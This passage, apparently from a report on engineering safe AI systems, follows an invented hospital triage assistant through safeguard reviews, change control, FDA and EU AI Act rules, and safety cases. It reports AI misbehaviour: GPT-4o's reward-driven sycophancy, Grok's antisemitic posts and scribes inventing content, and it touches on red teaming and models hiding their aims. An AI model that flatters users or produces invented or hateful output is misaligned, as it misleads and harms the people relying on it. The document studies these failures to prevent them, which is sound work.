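Scribes make other mistakes when they summarise. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave the same 142 consultations to three commercial products and checked the 565 resulting notes against transcripts. They found at least one confirmed error in 31.3% of the notes. Two products described physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls. The researchers say the rate could be anywhere from 28% to 97%, depending on how strictly reviewers judge. They also gave the products no patient records. Excluding invented identities and dates, which a record might have prevented, the rate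 falls to 24.8%.

A scribe can also leave something out. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites an evaluation with an omission rate of 3.45% and an invention rate of 1.47%. The paper suggests that clinicians may be less likely to notice missing information than a visible mistake. Software may not catch omissions reliably either, since *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that language models performed close to chance when asked whether a note had left anything out. Nabla's check starts from the facts in the note, so it can't find a symptom that the note omits.

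Clinicians in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* considered their scribe safe as long as somebody checked every note. To make that check more reliable, a hospital could have the scribe keep each recording until the clinician signs the note, and let the clinician replay the audio behind any sentence. After the signature, the scribe would delete the audio except for a small random sample that patients had agreed to let the hospital keep for checking. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses people with aphasia as its case study in auditing speech software, and a hospital's sample should include such patients too.

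### Reviewing existing safeguards

Safety engineers usually start with hazards and add safeguards for them, according to the National Academies. An integrator who adds AI to an existing product should also work backward from each existing safeguard to its hazard, because the old product may guard against something the AI team has never considered. This review has five steps.

1. **List every existing safeguard.** The list should include people's habits as well as devices. The integrator should ask the makers of the old parts and the staff who use them, and watch a normal shift, because official job descriptions leave things out. Uber's described the second person as someone who took notes.
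2. **State what each one protects against.** This includes the conditions in which it works and how well. For Volvo's braking, the entry would give the types of obstacle, the speeds, and how much speed the system can remove.
3. **Find out what the new component does to it.** The component may switch a safeguard off, deprive it of information, or give people less reason to pay attention. An STPA diagram of who controls what can help here.
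4. **Name the replacement and the evidence for it.** Before anyone disables a safeguard, a named person should show that something else covers the same hazard in the same conditions. The test has to use the assembled product with the old safeguard off.
5. **Look for replacements that share a weakness.** If several entries name the same person or component, one failure can remove all of them. At Uber, three entries would have named the operator.

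The third step also catches safeguards that no one plans to remove. When Cruise took the drivers out of its cars, it also lost their ability to check under the cars, though no one had to decide to remove that safeguard.

The hospital's review might contain the following entries, which are invented.

| Existing safeguard | What it protects against | Proposed change | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|---|
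| An automatic reply tells patients with urgent symptoms to call an ambulance | A patient waits for a written answer during a heart attack | Turn it off, because patients would receive two replies | Every test patient still gets this advice within a minute, even when the filter or model is down |
| A nurse answers the telephone at night and asks questions | A patient plays down serious symptoms | Move the nurse to the message queue | During two months with both running, clinicians find no type of emergency that only the telephone nurse recognised |
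| A nurse writes each reply | An answer overlooks part of the message | The assistant writes a draft | With drafts, nurses overlook no more of the important details in test messages than when they write the replies themselves |

The last test needs a comparison with the old way of working. A hospital learns little from finding that nurses catch 90% of faulty drafts unless it also knows how often nurses made the same mistakes when they wrote replies themselves.

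The review takes time, and nobody appears to have measured how many accidents it would prevent. Uber already had the facts it needed for its own list before the crash, including the operators' phone use and the limits of its vehicles' braking, although the right entries are easy to identify in hindsight. It had no safety division or dedicated safety manager to consider those facts together.

### When to switch a safeguard off

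Keeping every old safeguard can also be dangerous. Two systems that both control the brakes may interfere with each other, and if two alarms ring for every message, nurses may learn to ignore both. Uber's worry about unnecessary braking was also reasonable, because more sudden stops could have caused more rear-end collisions. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in automated mode, another vehicle had rear-ended the test car.

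A real conflict can justify switching a safeguard off, but the integrator should look for a less drastic solution first. It may be possible to separate the two systems, as Uber eventually did by changing its radar frequency, or to decide which one has priority. Sometimes the integrator can keep part of a safeguard. Volvo's collision warning could have stayed on without causing a braking conflict, because a warning sends no command to the brakes, but the two companies would still have had to solve the radar problem.

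A partial safeguard may make a crash less severe without preventing it. By the NTSB's figures, the operator had to brake fully about 2.0 seconds before impact to stop in time. Volvo's warning would have come 2.5 seconds before impact, leaving her about half a second to look up, understand what was happening and press the pedal. She would probably have been too late to stop, but might have hit the pedestrian at a lower speed.

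If the integrator can't avoid disabling a safeguard, it can restrict the product until the replacement is ready. Uber could have tested at 25 mph from the start. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 25 mph needs less than a third of the distance that it needs at 45 mph:

(25 ÷ 45)² ≈ 0.31

It could also have stayed on a closed track while engineers worked on the radar. The review entry should then have an end date, so that someone has to justify leaving the safeguard off for another month.

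The hospital's conflict is easier to resolve. The hospital can put the advice about calling an ambulance at the top of every reply the assistant sends, and keep the old automatic reply for any message the assistant hasn't answered within a minute.

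## Changing a system that is already in use

Once the hospital's assistant is in daily use, people will want to change it. Nurses will ask for fewer false alarms, and the filter's maker will offer a better version. Any bad change will reach patients who already rely on the assistant. In 2025 two AI companies published accounts of updates that went wrong in this way.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

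OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fuller account. During training, the model writes replies, several *reward signals* score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

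A restraint can weaken like this without anyone editing it. OpenAI published no scores for these signals, but suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal counts for 30% of the total, the honest reply wins by 0.71 to 0.69. At 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68, although the main signal's scores haven't changed.

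The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI tested the combined model, and the results of its stored tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives two versions to different users and compares the results, the small group with the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

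OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but no release test measured it. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. The A/B test could hardly make up for this because, like the new reward signal, it depended on what users liked. A larger trial would only have measured users' liking for flattery more precisely.

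By Sunday, OpenAI could see a problem. It changed the model's prompt late that night to reduce the sycophancy, then began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics look good, and to announce small updates too.

Willison (2025) called OpenAI's first statement "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a service outage. OpenAI's admission that it overrode its testers' doubts makes the account more believable. Still, OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no test scores or weights for the reward signals, so outsiders can't check how much the thumbs signal contributed.

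### Old code in Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated code upstream of the bot, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler*. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that the update was active for 16 hours and that *deprecated* code, meaning old code that developers should no longer use, made Grok susceptible to X users' posts, including extremist ones. xAI said the update had brought back old instructions and the fault was independent of the underlying language model. The company says it removed the old code and restructured the whole system. It also froze Grok's account on X, although people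 could still use the chatbot privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*.

If xAI is right, testing the model alone would not have found the fault, because the model hadn't changed. The test would have had to send posts through the same code that handles real ones. The hospital can guard against this fault by recording the complete text that reaches its model and comparing the fixed part with the approved prompt. It should also delete old prompts from the live system so that the software can't load them by mistake.

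But the code may not be the full explanation. Czopek (2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*) reports that xAI had changed Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Czopek thinks Grok's training and the material it draws on probably contributed too. On 12 July, Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the prompt, but too much "garbage" was coming in at the foundation model level.

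These explanations are compatible if the old code triggered behaviour the model had already learned. xAI could test this by replaying the same posts in all four combinations of with or without the old code and with or without the new published instructions. Outsiders can read the published instructions, but they can't run that experiment or confirm that the restructured system contains no other copy of the old code.

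### Tracing what a change affects

Before releasing a change, a team can use *change-impact analysis* to work out which of its earlier results still apply. Suppose the filter's maker offers the hospital version 5.2, which should produce fewer false alarms. The IT department records what differs from version 5.1, who asked for the change, and what else will change in the same release. It then follows the arrows from the filter in its STPA diagram and searches its assumptions register and handover records for anything that depends on the filter.

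| What the five-minute rule relies on | How version 5.2 could affect it | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| The filter misses at most 5% of emergencies | Fewer false alarms may come with more missed emergencies | The 2,300 stored emergency messages, on both versions |
| The filter flags an emergency within 30 seconds | The new version may be slower | A timing test at the busiest hour |
| The filter works in the patients' languages | The maker may have retrained it mostly on English | The Polish messages, with a separate score |
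| The model catches most of what the filter misses | Both may now miss the same messages | A count of emergencies that both miss |
| The software firm's tests of its model still apply | The firm ran them with filter 5.1 | The firm's tests, after the hospital has told its safety engineer |
| A nurse opens a flagged message within three minutes | Fewer flags should make this easier | Nothing, unless the number of flags rises |

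The last row records a decision not to retest, so that a colleague can challenge the reasoning. If the hospital can rerun every automatic test overnight, it should, even where the analysis finds no connection. The analysis then matters most for tests that take up people's time, such as putting faulty drafts into the nurses' practice queue.

The same exercise can expose missing tests. If OpenAI had listed its written rules beside the tests that covered them, it would have found that no test covered the rule on sycophancy.

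The team should decide what counts as a pass before it sees any results. It also needs to decide how to handle doubts that nobody can measure. The hospital might ask five nurses to use the new version for a day and delay the release if two of them think something is wrong, even if they can't say what. This will sometimes delay a good update, but waiting a few days does little harm if the old version works.

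### Prompts, thresholds and routing

A team may spend weeks reviewing new weights, then change a prompt in an afternoon. That speed helps in an emergency, as it did for OpenAI on that Sunday night. But since a few sentences in a prompt can curb a model's bad behavior for millions of people, a similar edit can presumably introduce bad behavior just as quickly.

Changing a single number can matter as much. Suppose the assistant now serves a group of hospitals that receive 10,000 messages a day, 100 of them emergencies. The filter scores each message from 0 to 100 and flags any that score above 30. It catches 95 of the emergencies and raises 400 false alarms. Nurses complain, so somebody raises the threshold to 50. False alarms fall to 200, but the filter now misses ten emergencies a day instead of five.

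The hospital's register wouldn't show this change, because the nightly check compares only the filter's version number, which is still 5.1. Changing the rules for *routing*, which determine where each message goes, can cause similar trouble. To save money, an engineer might send every message of fewer than ten words to a smaller model, including a patient's urgent message such as "Chest pain, can't breathe."

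One remedy is to give the whole configuration a single version number, covering the model, prompt, thresholds, routing rules and documents the search tool can find. Any edit creates a new version, and somebody has to assess its impact. Assessing a spelling correction in the greeting might take two minutes, while a new threshold would need to be tested on the stored emergency messages.

### What a small trial can detect

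Many companies use a *staged release*, which gives a new version to a small share of users first. If the hospitals send 2% of their messages through filter 5.2, the trial will receive 200 messages a day, including about two emergencies. Suppose the staff want to know whether the combined miss rate of the filter and the model has doubled from 1% to 2%. The earlier calculation required about 2,300 emergencies for each version:

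2,300 ÷ 2 = 1,150 days, or more than three years

The old version handles 98 emergencies a day in the meantime, so the staff would know its miss rate very accurately. By the same formula, this reduces the number needed for the new version to about 1,550, but the trial would still take more than two years. The hospital must therefore rely mostly on stored messages, because it can run all 2,300 through both versions before any patient depends on the new one.

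A short trial can still reveal a severe failure. If the new version missed half of all emergencies, the chance that it would miss at least one of the six emergencies in three days would be 1 − 0.5⁶, or about 98%. If it missed 10%, the chance would be only 47%. Someone also has to notice the miss, so a clinician should read every message in the trial, including those that neither the filter nor the model flagged.

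The trial is better suited to finding problems that show up in ordinary messages, such as crashes, delays and badly worded drafts. It can also reveal a change in the number of flags. Version 5.1 flags about 5% of messages, or roughly 70 of the 1,400 in a week's trial. If version 5.2 flagged only 35, the drop probably wouldn't be due to chance. It could mean fewer false alarms or more missed emergencies, and the clinician's reading would help show which.

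Another method is *shadow deployment*, in which the new version processes real messages but nobody acts on its results. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists it among the methods the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is considering for evaluating medical devices. In shadow mode, the new filter could process all 10,000 messages a day, so it would receive 2,300 emergencies in 23 days. To compare the two versions, clinicians would need to read only the messages that the versions classified differently.

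Shadow deployment uses extra computing power and can't show how nurses will react to the new version's flags, so it fits between the stored tests and the trial. After that, the hospitals might move from 2% of messages to 10%, then 50%, then all of them. Each stage needs a minimum waiting time and a stopping condition. The trial group must include the clinic with Polish-speaking patients.

### Going back to the old version

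If a rollback took the hospitals 24 hours, as it took OpenAI, 100 emergencies would arrive during it after a full release. If the hospitals keep the old version running beside the new one, they can return to it in minutes by redirecting messages. They have to keep the old model, prompt and settings together, practise the switch, and give someone on duty at four in the morning the authority to make it.

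An old version can cause its own problems, because the developers may have replaced it for a good reason, or other parts of the system may have changed since. The team should also run the stored tests on the fallback version while it is connected to the current system. Switching back doesn't help patients whose messages the faulty version has already processed. A nurse has to reread those messages, starting with the most recent.

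### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally needs new permission from the FDA for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This works poorly for makers who want to retrain an AI model every few months, so in December 2022 Congress explicitly authorized the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. Submitting a plan is optional, but once it is approved, the maker can make the planned changes without asking again.

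FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts:

- The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes that the maker intends, with the performance that each must reach.
- The *modification protocol* sets out how the maker will manage data, retrain the model, test it against limits fixed in advance, and release the update.
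- The *impact assessment* covers the benefits and risks, and how the tests control those risks.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the edition of August that year, keeps these three parts.

*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (Paulsen, Jacobs and Adebowale, 2025), a set of slides from a seminar by FDA staff, gives the example of a device that highlights possible cancers in images. The device's change control plan lets the maker speed it up if accuracy stays above a set level. Retraining makes it 20% faster with statistically equivalent accuracy, so the maker can release the update and only has to document it. The maker then wants to use the device with a different dose of the accompanying drug. The plan doesn't mention this change, so the maker has to apply again.

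The impact assessment also has to cover how the changes affect one another and their cumulative effect. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o each looked good individually, but together they may have made the model more sycophantic. A maker can assess only the effects it thinks of, so OpenAI could still have approved the update under a plan that didn't measure sycophancy.

According to the FDA, a device changed in breach of an authorised plan would generally count as "adulterated and misbranded", so the maker couldn't lawfully sell it. This gives the plan's tests legal weight, although the guidance itself isn't binding.

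### Substantial modification in the EU

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change, made after a system has gone on the market or into service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original *conformity assessment*, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed.

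Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning in use, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider settled them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. This resembles the American plan, but the Act doesn't lay out a three-part format.

The definition depends on a change's effect, so it applies to thresholds and prompts as well as weights. If the hospitals' assistant counts as high-risk, accuracy is one of the Act's requirements, and twice as many missed emergencies from the filter's higher threshold would surely affect it. But the Act doesn't say how large a loss of accuracy has to be, so a provider could argue that a rise in missed emergencies from 5% to 6% doesn't count. A provider can avoid this argument by stating in its first assessment how far it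 may move the threshold and which tests it will run.

### A supplier's change without notice

Both sets of rules work best when the company responsible for the product decides to change it. Suppose instead that a firm sells the assistant and filter together as a medical device, but another company makes the filter, runs it on its own computers, and installs a new version without telling anyone.

An American change control plan doesn't help much here. Even if the plan lists "updates to the filter", the firm must test each update before releasing it, and patients are already using this update. The FDA counts it as a deviation when a firm doesn't or can't follow its plan, so the firm could be in breach before it knows anything has changed.

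The EU's definition covers the case better in principle, because it doesn't require the provider to have made the change. If the new filter misses more emergencies, the product may have undergone a substantial modification and need a new assessment. But the firm can't arrange one for a change it hasn't noticed. Under Article 25, the firm could argue that the filter's maker has become the provider and taken over the firm's duties. It is uncertain whether a court would agree when the supplier had updated its own component, and the argument wouldn't help a patient whose emergency the filter had already missed.

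In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it describes as neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. The paper asks how device makers should detect and evaluate changes to other companies' foundation models, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

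The paper raises the idea of a voluntary file in which a model's supplier would give the FDA confidential information for reviewing devices built on the model. The file could include a commitment to give notice of updates, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). But the paper acknowledges that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose". The supplier would also have to promise to notify the device maker, since telling only the FDA wouldn't protect patients immediately.

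The paper also raises the question of whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies with FDA applications, strongly favours this. It argues that a study before release measures one frozen version, while monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted. The argument is good when failures are common, but monitoring may take a long time to detect rare ones, and patients bear the risk meanwhile. A single hospital with ten emergencies a day would need 230 days to collect 2,300.

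For now, the firm has to protect itself through its contract and its own tests. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate a fixed version and notice of changes, and it has suggested rerunning a performance test every night to catch unannounced ones. The nightly test can be small if its only purpose is to detect that something has changed. Even mild compression changed at least 3% of the labels in Kaya's experiments. If an update changed the filter's decision on 3% of messages independently, 100 stored messages would reveal at least one difference with a probability of:

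1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Some online services give slightly different answers to the same message from one day to the next. The firm should run the test for a week or two first, to learn how much variation is normal. A larger difference shows only that the filter has changed, and the firm still needs the 2,300 messages to find out whether it has become worse.

The hospitals need some protection while those tests run. Nurses can't read 10,000 messages a day within five minutes each, but the hospitals could switch on a list of danger words in several languages and flag any message that either the list or the filter catches. The list would cause more false alarms for a few hours, but it would run on the hospitals' own computers, where no supplier could change it overnight.

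## Building and checking the safety argument for the whole system

The hospital now has a diagram of who controls what, a register of assumptions, a handover record and a folder of test results. Somebody still has to decide whether these documents show that the assistant is safe enough to use. A safety case sets out the reasoning behind that decision so that someone else can check it.

### Claims, argument and evidence

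A *claim* in a safety case is a statement that could turn out to be false, and the *evidence* is a result that a reader can look up, such as a test report. The *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim. People sometimes leave out the argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published template that claims an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack and lists evidence without explaining why it supports the claim.

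The hospital's case for its five-minute rule might rest on four claims.

| Claim | Evidence | What the argument relies on |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% of emergencies get past both the filter and the model | A test on the 2,300 stored emergency messages | The messages resemble real ones, and the hospital still runs the versions it tested |
| A flagged message appears in the queue within 90 seconds | A timing test at the busiest hour | The whole message reaches the filter |
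| A nurse opens a flagged message within three minutes | Unannounced test emergencies, some at night | A nurse is on duty at every hour |
| The assistant can't answer an emergency alone | Attempts to send a reply by every route out of the system | No other component can send or close messages for it |

Because of the first claim, the hospital can't say the rule always holds. At ten emergencies a day, a 1% miss rate means about 36 missed messages a year. A named person has to accept the remaining risk or pay to reduce it. British safety regulation uses the standard "as low as reasonably practicable", under which the owner of a risk may stop reducing it when doing more would cost grossly more than it is worth.

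Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in *Goal Structuring Notation*, with the main claim at the top and lines leading down to the evidence. Feakins and colleagues trace the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 and cite a 2014 finding that three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

A team can build the safety argument for a single machine-learning component while developing it. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes how to do this in six stages, each producing part of the written argument. The method best suits components that learn from labelled examples before release, such as the hospital's filter.

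1. **Scoping.** The team works out which of the system's safety requirements the component has to meet, given the safeguards and people around it. A simple list of danger words running beside the filter could reduce what the filter has to achieve.
2. **Requirements.** The team turns each requirement into something it can measure on the model. For example, "identify pedestrians in their correct position" becomes a limit on the boxes that the software draws around people, which may be at most 10% larger than the smallest box that fits. The requirements must also cover unusual inputs, which for the filter would include misspelt messages.
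3. **Data.** The team specifies what the data must contain before collecting it. Hawkins and colleagues mention a model for predicting kidney failure whose training data came almost entirely from men (93.6%). Complete coverage is rarely possible. With 43 road signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, there are 16,856 combinations, so the team has to record the gaps and justify them.
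4. **Learning.** Developers train several candidate models and test them on data they kept out of the training. They log why they chose one, including how they set its thresholds.
5. **Verification.** People independent of the developers test the model on data that the developers have never seen, chosen to make it fail. They can also prove some properties mathematically. But a proof that tiny changes to an image's pixels don't affect the result reveals little about how the model copes with rain.
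6. **Deployment.** The team connects the component to the real system, tests it in realistic scenarios, and plans for wrong outputs. It then monitors the assumptions during operation, and repeats this stage for every update.

If the hospital's software firm had specified its data this way, it would probably have noticed that the old messages contained almost no emergencies.

AMLAS covers only the component, and Hawkins and colleagues warn against using it in isolation. A component's safety case depends on the system requirements already being right. AMLAS also requires testers to show that their test environment represents the real system, but doesn't explain how. The hospital therefore needs a safety case for the whole system as well as one for the filter. AMLAS also involves considerable paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a component that brakes for pedestrians,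 counts 34 pieces of safety evidence that the process produces. Hospitals can read it alongside *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the car industry's safety standards to components that use AI, including their data and on-road monitoring. UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, covers the whole autonomous vehicle. It requires a safety case, an independent assessment of that case, and measurements during operation that can show whether the case's claims still hold.

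### A safety case that software can recalculate

A company that releases a new version every week can't rewrite a long safety case each time. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) proposes the *Composable Assurance Framework*, which stores the safety case as data so that software can update it whenever a component changes.

Each test result becomes a *formal safety assertion*, a record with six fields. The table shows Zhao's example record for an image classifier beside an invented one for the hospital's filter.

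| Field | Image classifier | Emergency filter |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Robustness to attack | Detection of emergencies |
| Description | A sentence for human readers | A sentence for human readers |
| Metric | Accuracy under a named attack of a stated strength | Share of the maker's test emergencies that the filter flags |
| Value | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Evidence | The model file's digital fingerprint and the test log | The fingerprint of filter 5.1 and the test log |
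| Context | Model type, image collection and software version | Messages in English, threshold of 30 |

Three rules determine what happens to these records as the components move through development.

*Propagation* applies when a step changes a component. In Zhao's example, a chatbot's library has 8,000 documents with an accuracy score of 0.95, and somebody adds 2,000 with a score of 0.80. The software calculates the new score:

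(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) ÷ 10,000 = 0.92

Sometimes a safety property has to change between lifecycle stages. For example, a dataset either contains personal information or doesn't, but a model trained on it gets a score for how well it resists attempts to find out whose records were in the training data.

*Aggregation* combines components that work side by side. If two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on each answer, Zhao suggests giving the pair the lower score, 0.6.

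*Dependency* means that one claim counts only if others hold. For example, the chatbot counts as truthful only if the team has verified that its documents are accurate and its search works well. A search score, in turn, counts only if the model's training finished properly.

The records form a network, and when one component changes, the software recalculates only what depends on it. Before a release, it compares the results with a written policy and blocks any version that fails. After release, a monitor keeps adding records. In Zhao's example, a factual error rate of 3% or more alerts an engineer, and a rate above 4% automatically restores the previous version.

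Zhao evaluated the framework by walking through one example, in which a chatbot's error rate rises from 2% to 5% and the software restores the old version. Zhao calls this a proof of concept. It involved no trial with a working team, no count of faults found and no comparison with ordinary release tests. Zhao estimated from the number of components that a full check takes seconds. The rollback may not help, because Zhao attributes the errors to users asking about topics that the library covers poorly, and the old version would presumably have the same gap.

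### Shared failures and missing assumptions

Whether taking the lower score is conservative, as Zhao describes it, depends on how the components work together. Suppose one component works on 95% of messages and another on 98%. If the system needs both, it works on between 93% and 95% of messages, so the lower score is the best possible result. If either one is enough, as with the hospital's filter and model, the system works on between 98% and 100%. The lower score is then conservative but uninformative, since it stays at 95% whether the model catches all of the filter's misses or only 60% of them.

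The hospital can only find out by testing the two on the same messages. It could store the result as an assertion about the pair, but none of Zhao's rules requires the test. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, pay more attention to shared failures. They recommend treating every AI component as an untrusted black box that something outside it must check. They add that a checker that also uses AI should be different from the component it checks. They don't explain how to measure that difference in their two-page position paper, but one way is the hospital's count of emergencies that both components miss.

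Averages can hide a similar problem. The score of 0.92 is correct for the library as a whole, but the score for the new documents is 0.80, and some users ask mostly about those.

The framework also handles missing assumptions poorly. The filter's record lists its context as "English", but the rules don't compare that with where the filter will run. The sample policies check only whether scores are high enough or claims are valid, so a filter that scored 0.99 on English messages could be approved for a hospital with Polish-speaking patients. A team could add the comparison as a dependency, as in assume–guarantee reasoning. But software can't check an assumption that nobody has recorded, such as the presence of a nurse. Zhao suggests adding signed expert reviews to the network, which would help if the expert thought to ask about night staffing.

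The fingerprints are the most useful part of the proposal. If the software firm compresses its model, the file's fingerprint changes and the old evidence no longer matches. A hospital could adopt this check without the rest of the framework. For a joint test, it would have to store the fingerprints of both the filter and the model, or a new model could go undetected when the filter stayed the same.

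### Decisions made long before release

Many recent safety cases concern *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models. Feakins and colleagues argue that this work focuses on whether a finished model is safe to release and neglects the decisions that shaped it. They contrast this with aviation, where a plane is safe to fly because engineers reduced risks throughout its design, and "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

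Feakins and colleagues think a safety case should cover, for instance, whether the developer removed information about weapons from the training data, and whether it considered the risks of a design whose reasoning is harder to follow. Clymer and colleagues, whose framework later work builds on, focused on decisions about release. Other researchers have proposed a separate case for the first phase of training. Feakins and colleagues object to splitting the case this way because each step affects the others.

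The criticism seems fair, though it is about emphasis. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that some of the work they criticise mentions earlier stages, and that its testing methods are rigorous. Their own sample argument covers a model that hides its real aims and one that helps someone make weapons of mass destruction. It has evidence for development, release and later operation, but the evidence comes from published research, and they haven't applied the argument to a real model.

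A safety case for the hospital's assistant that started with the data would have to account for the missing emergencies, which the release tests did not reveal because of the filter. But the hospital may never learn how the base model's supplier chose its data, so it has to rely on what the supplier is willing to disclose.

### Auditing effects that build up along the supply chain

An outside auditor has the same difficulty, because each company sees only its own part. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a mental health chatbot that a company provides for its staff. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed", and a database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another company's service classifies the combined messages as a crisis, a language model writes a reply to match, and the passing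 complaint ends up as a formal report to the employer.

An audit of the language model might find nothing wrong, since the model responded sensibly to its input. An audit of the finished chatbot might detect the unnecessary report but not its cause. Neumann and Singh call this build-up of effects a *cascade* and propose auditing it directly. Auditors would trace how each component changes the data, test the system in different configurations, and check whether safety components still work where parts connect. They would also record which company controls each part.

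The proposal is conceptual, and Neumann and Singh report no trial audit. The hospital could try a small version by saving a test message after each component, then changing one component at a time. Five components that can each be on or off give 32 configurations, so starting with the components that handle emergencies would be sensible. A full audit would be harder because it needs records from several companies, and because AI agents that choose their own tools may create a different chain for every task.

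### Attacking the whole system

*Red teaming* means trying to make a system fail before an attacker or an unlucky user does. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) criticize most AI red teams for attacking only the model. They propose that lawyers, managers and subject experts help challenge the whole project at seven stages, from the first idea to retirement. At the start, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI and what the system must never do.

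A red team at the hospital could send 300 false emergencies to a test copy of the queue at four in the morning, without attacking the model. It would then time how long a nurse on the practice shift takes to find one realistic message about chest pain.

*Violet Teaming in Practice* (Batalis, Connors and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot workshop in which experts found a similar weakness. *Violet teaming* combines the search for weaknesses with work on solutions. Groups of four or five experts proposed an imaginary AI tool for detecting disease outbreaks, then spent about an hour planning how to misuse it and another hour planning how to introduce it safely. The groups thought the tool would be of little use for designing a more dangerous pathogen, though public and policy discussions at the time often raised that concern about such tools. They thought an attacker was more likely to flood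 the system with false alarms to hide a real attack.

Later sessions also led some groups to revise their earlier proposals. These are the organisers' observations of one workshop, with no comparison group of experts discussing the same tool in a different format. Majumdar and colleagues warn that any such exercise becomes a performance unless somebody records the findings, fixes the problems and tests the fixes.

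### Whether any of this prevents failures

None of these sources measures how many failures a method prevented. The best evidence for safety cases is their long use in dangerous industries, but those industries also have inspectors, strict design rules and compulsory incident reports, so the effect of the safety case is hard to isolate. Hawkins and colleagues planned case studies of AMLAS when they published the guidance. A case study can show that a team is able to follow the method, but not that the method makes the product safer.

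Researchers could test the methods more directly by planting faults in a system, such as an outdated test report, a language the system was never tested in, and an assumption no one is responsible for. Several teams would then review the system, some with a safety case and some with an ordinary checklist, and the researchers would count the faults each team found.

### How to review a safety case

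A reviewer with a day to spare can't check everything, but can check one important claim thoroughly. The procedure has four steps:

1. **Follow the claim down to its evidence.** Open the original test report, because a summary may leave out the conditions of the test.
2. **Compare the version tested with the version running.** This includes every component that affected the result, with its prompt and thresholds.
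3. **Ask who owns each assumption and when they last checked it.** A check that predates a relevant change is out of date.
4. **Look for evidence that would defeat the claim.** Decide what would make the claim false, then search for it in incident logs, complaints and unreported tests.

Suppose the reviewer chooses the hospital's claim that at most 1% of emergencies get past both the filter and the model. According to the test report, filter 5.1 missed 115 of the 2,300 stored emergencies, and the model caught all but nine of those. Nine in 2,300 is about 0.4%, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 0.7%, so the report supports the claim.

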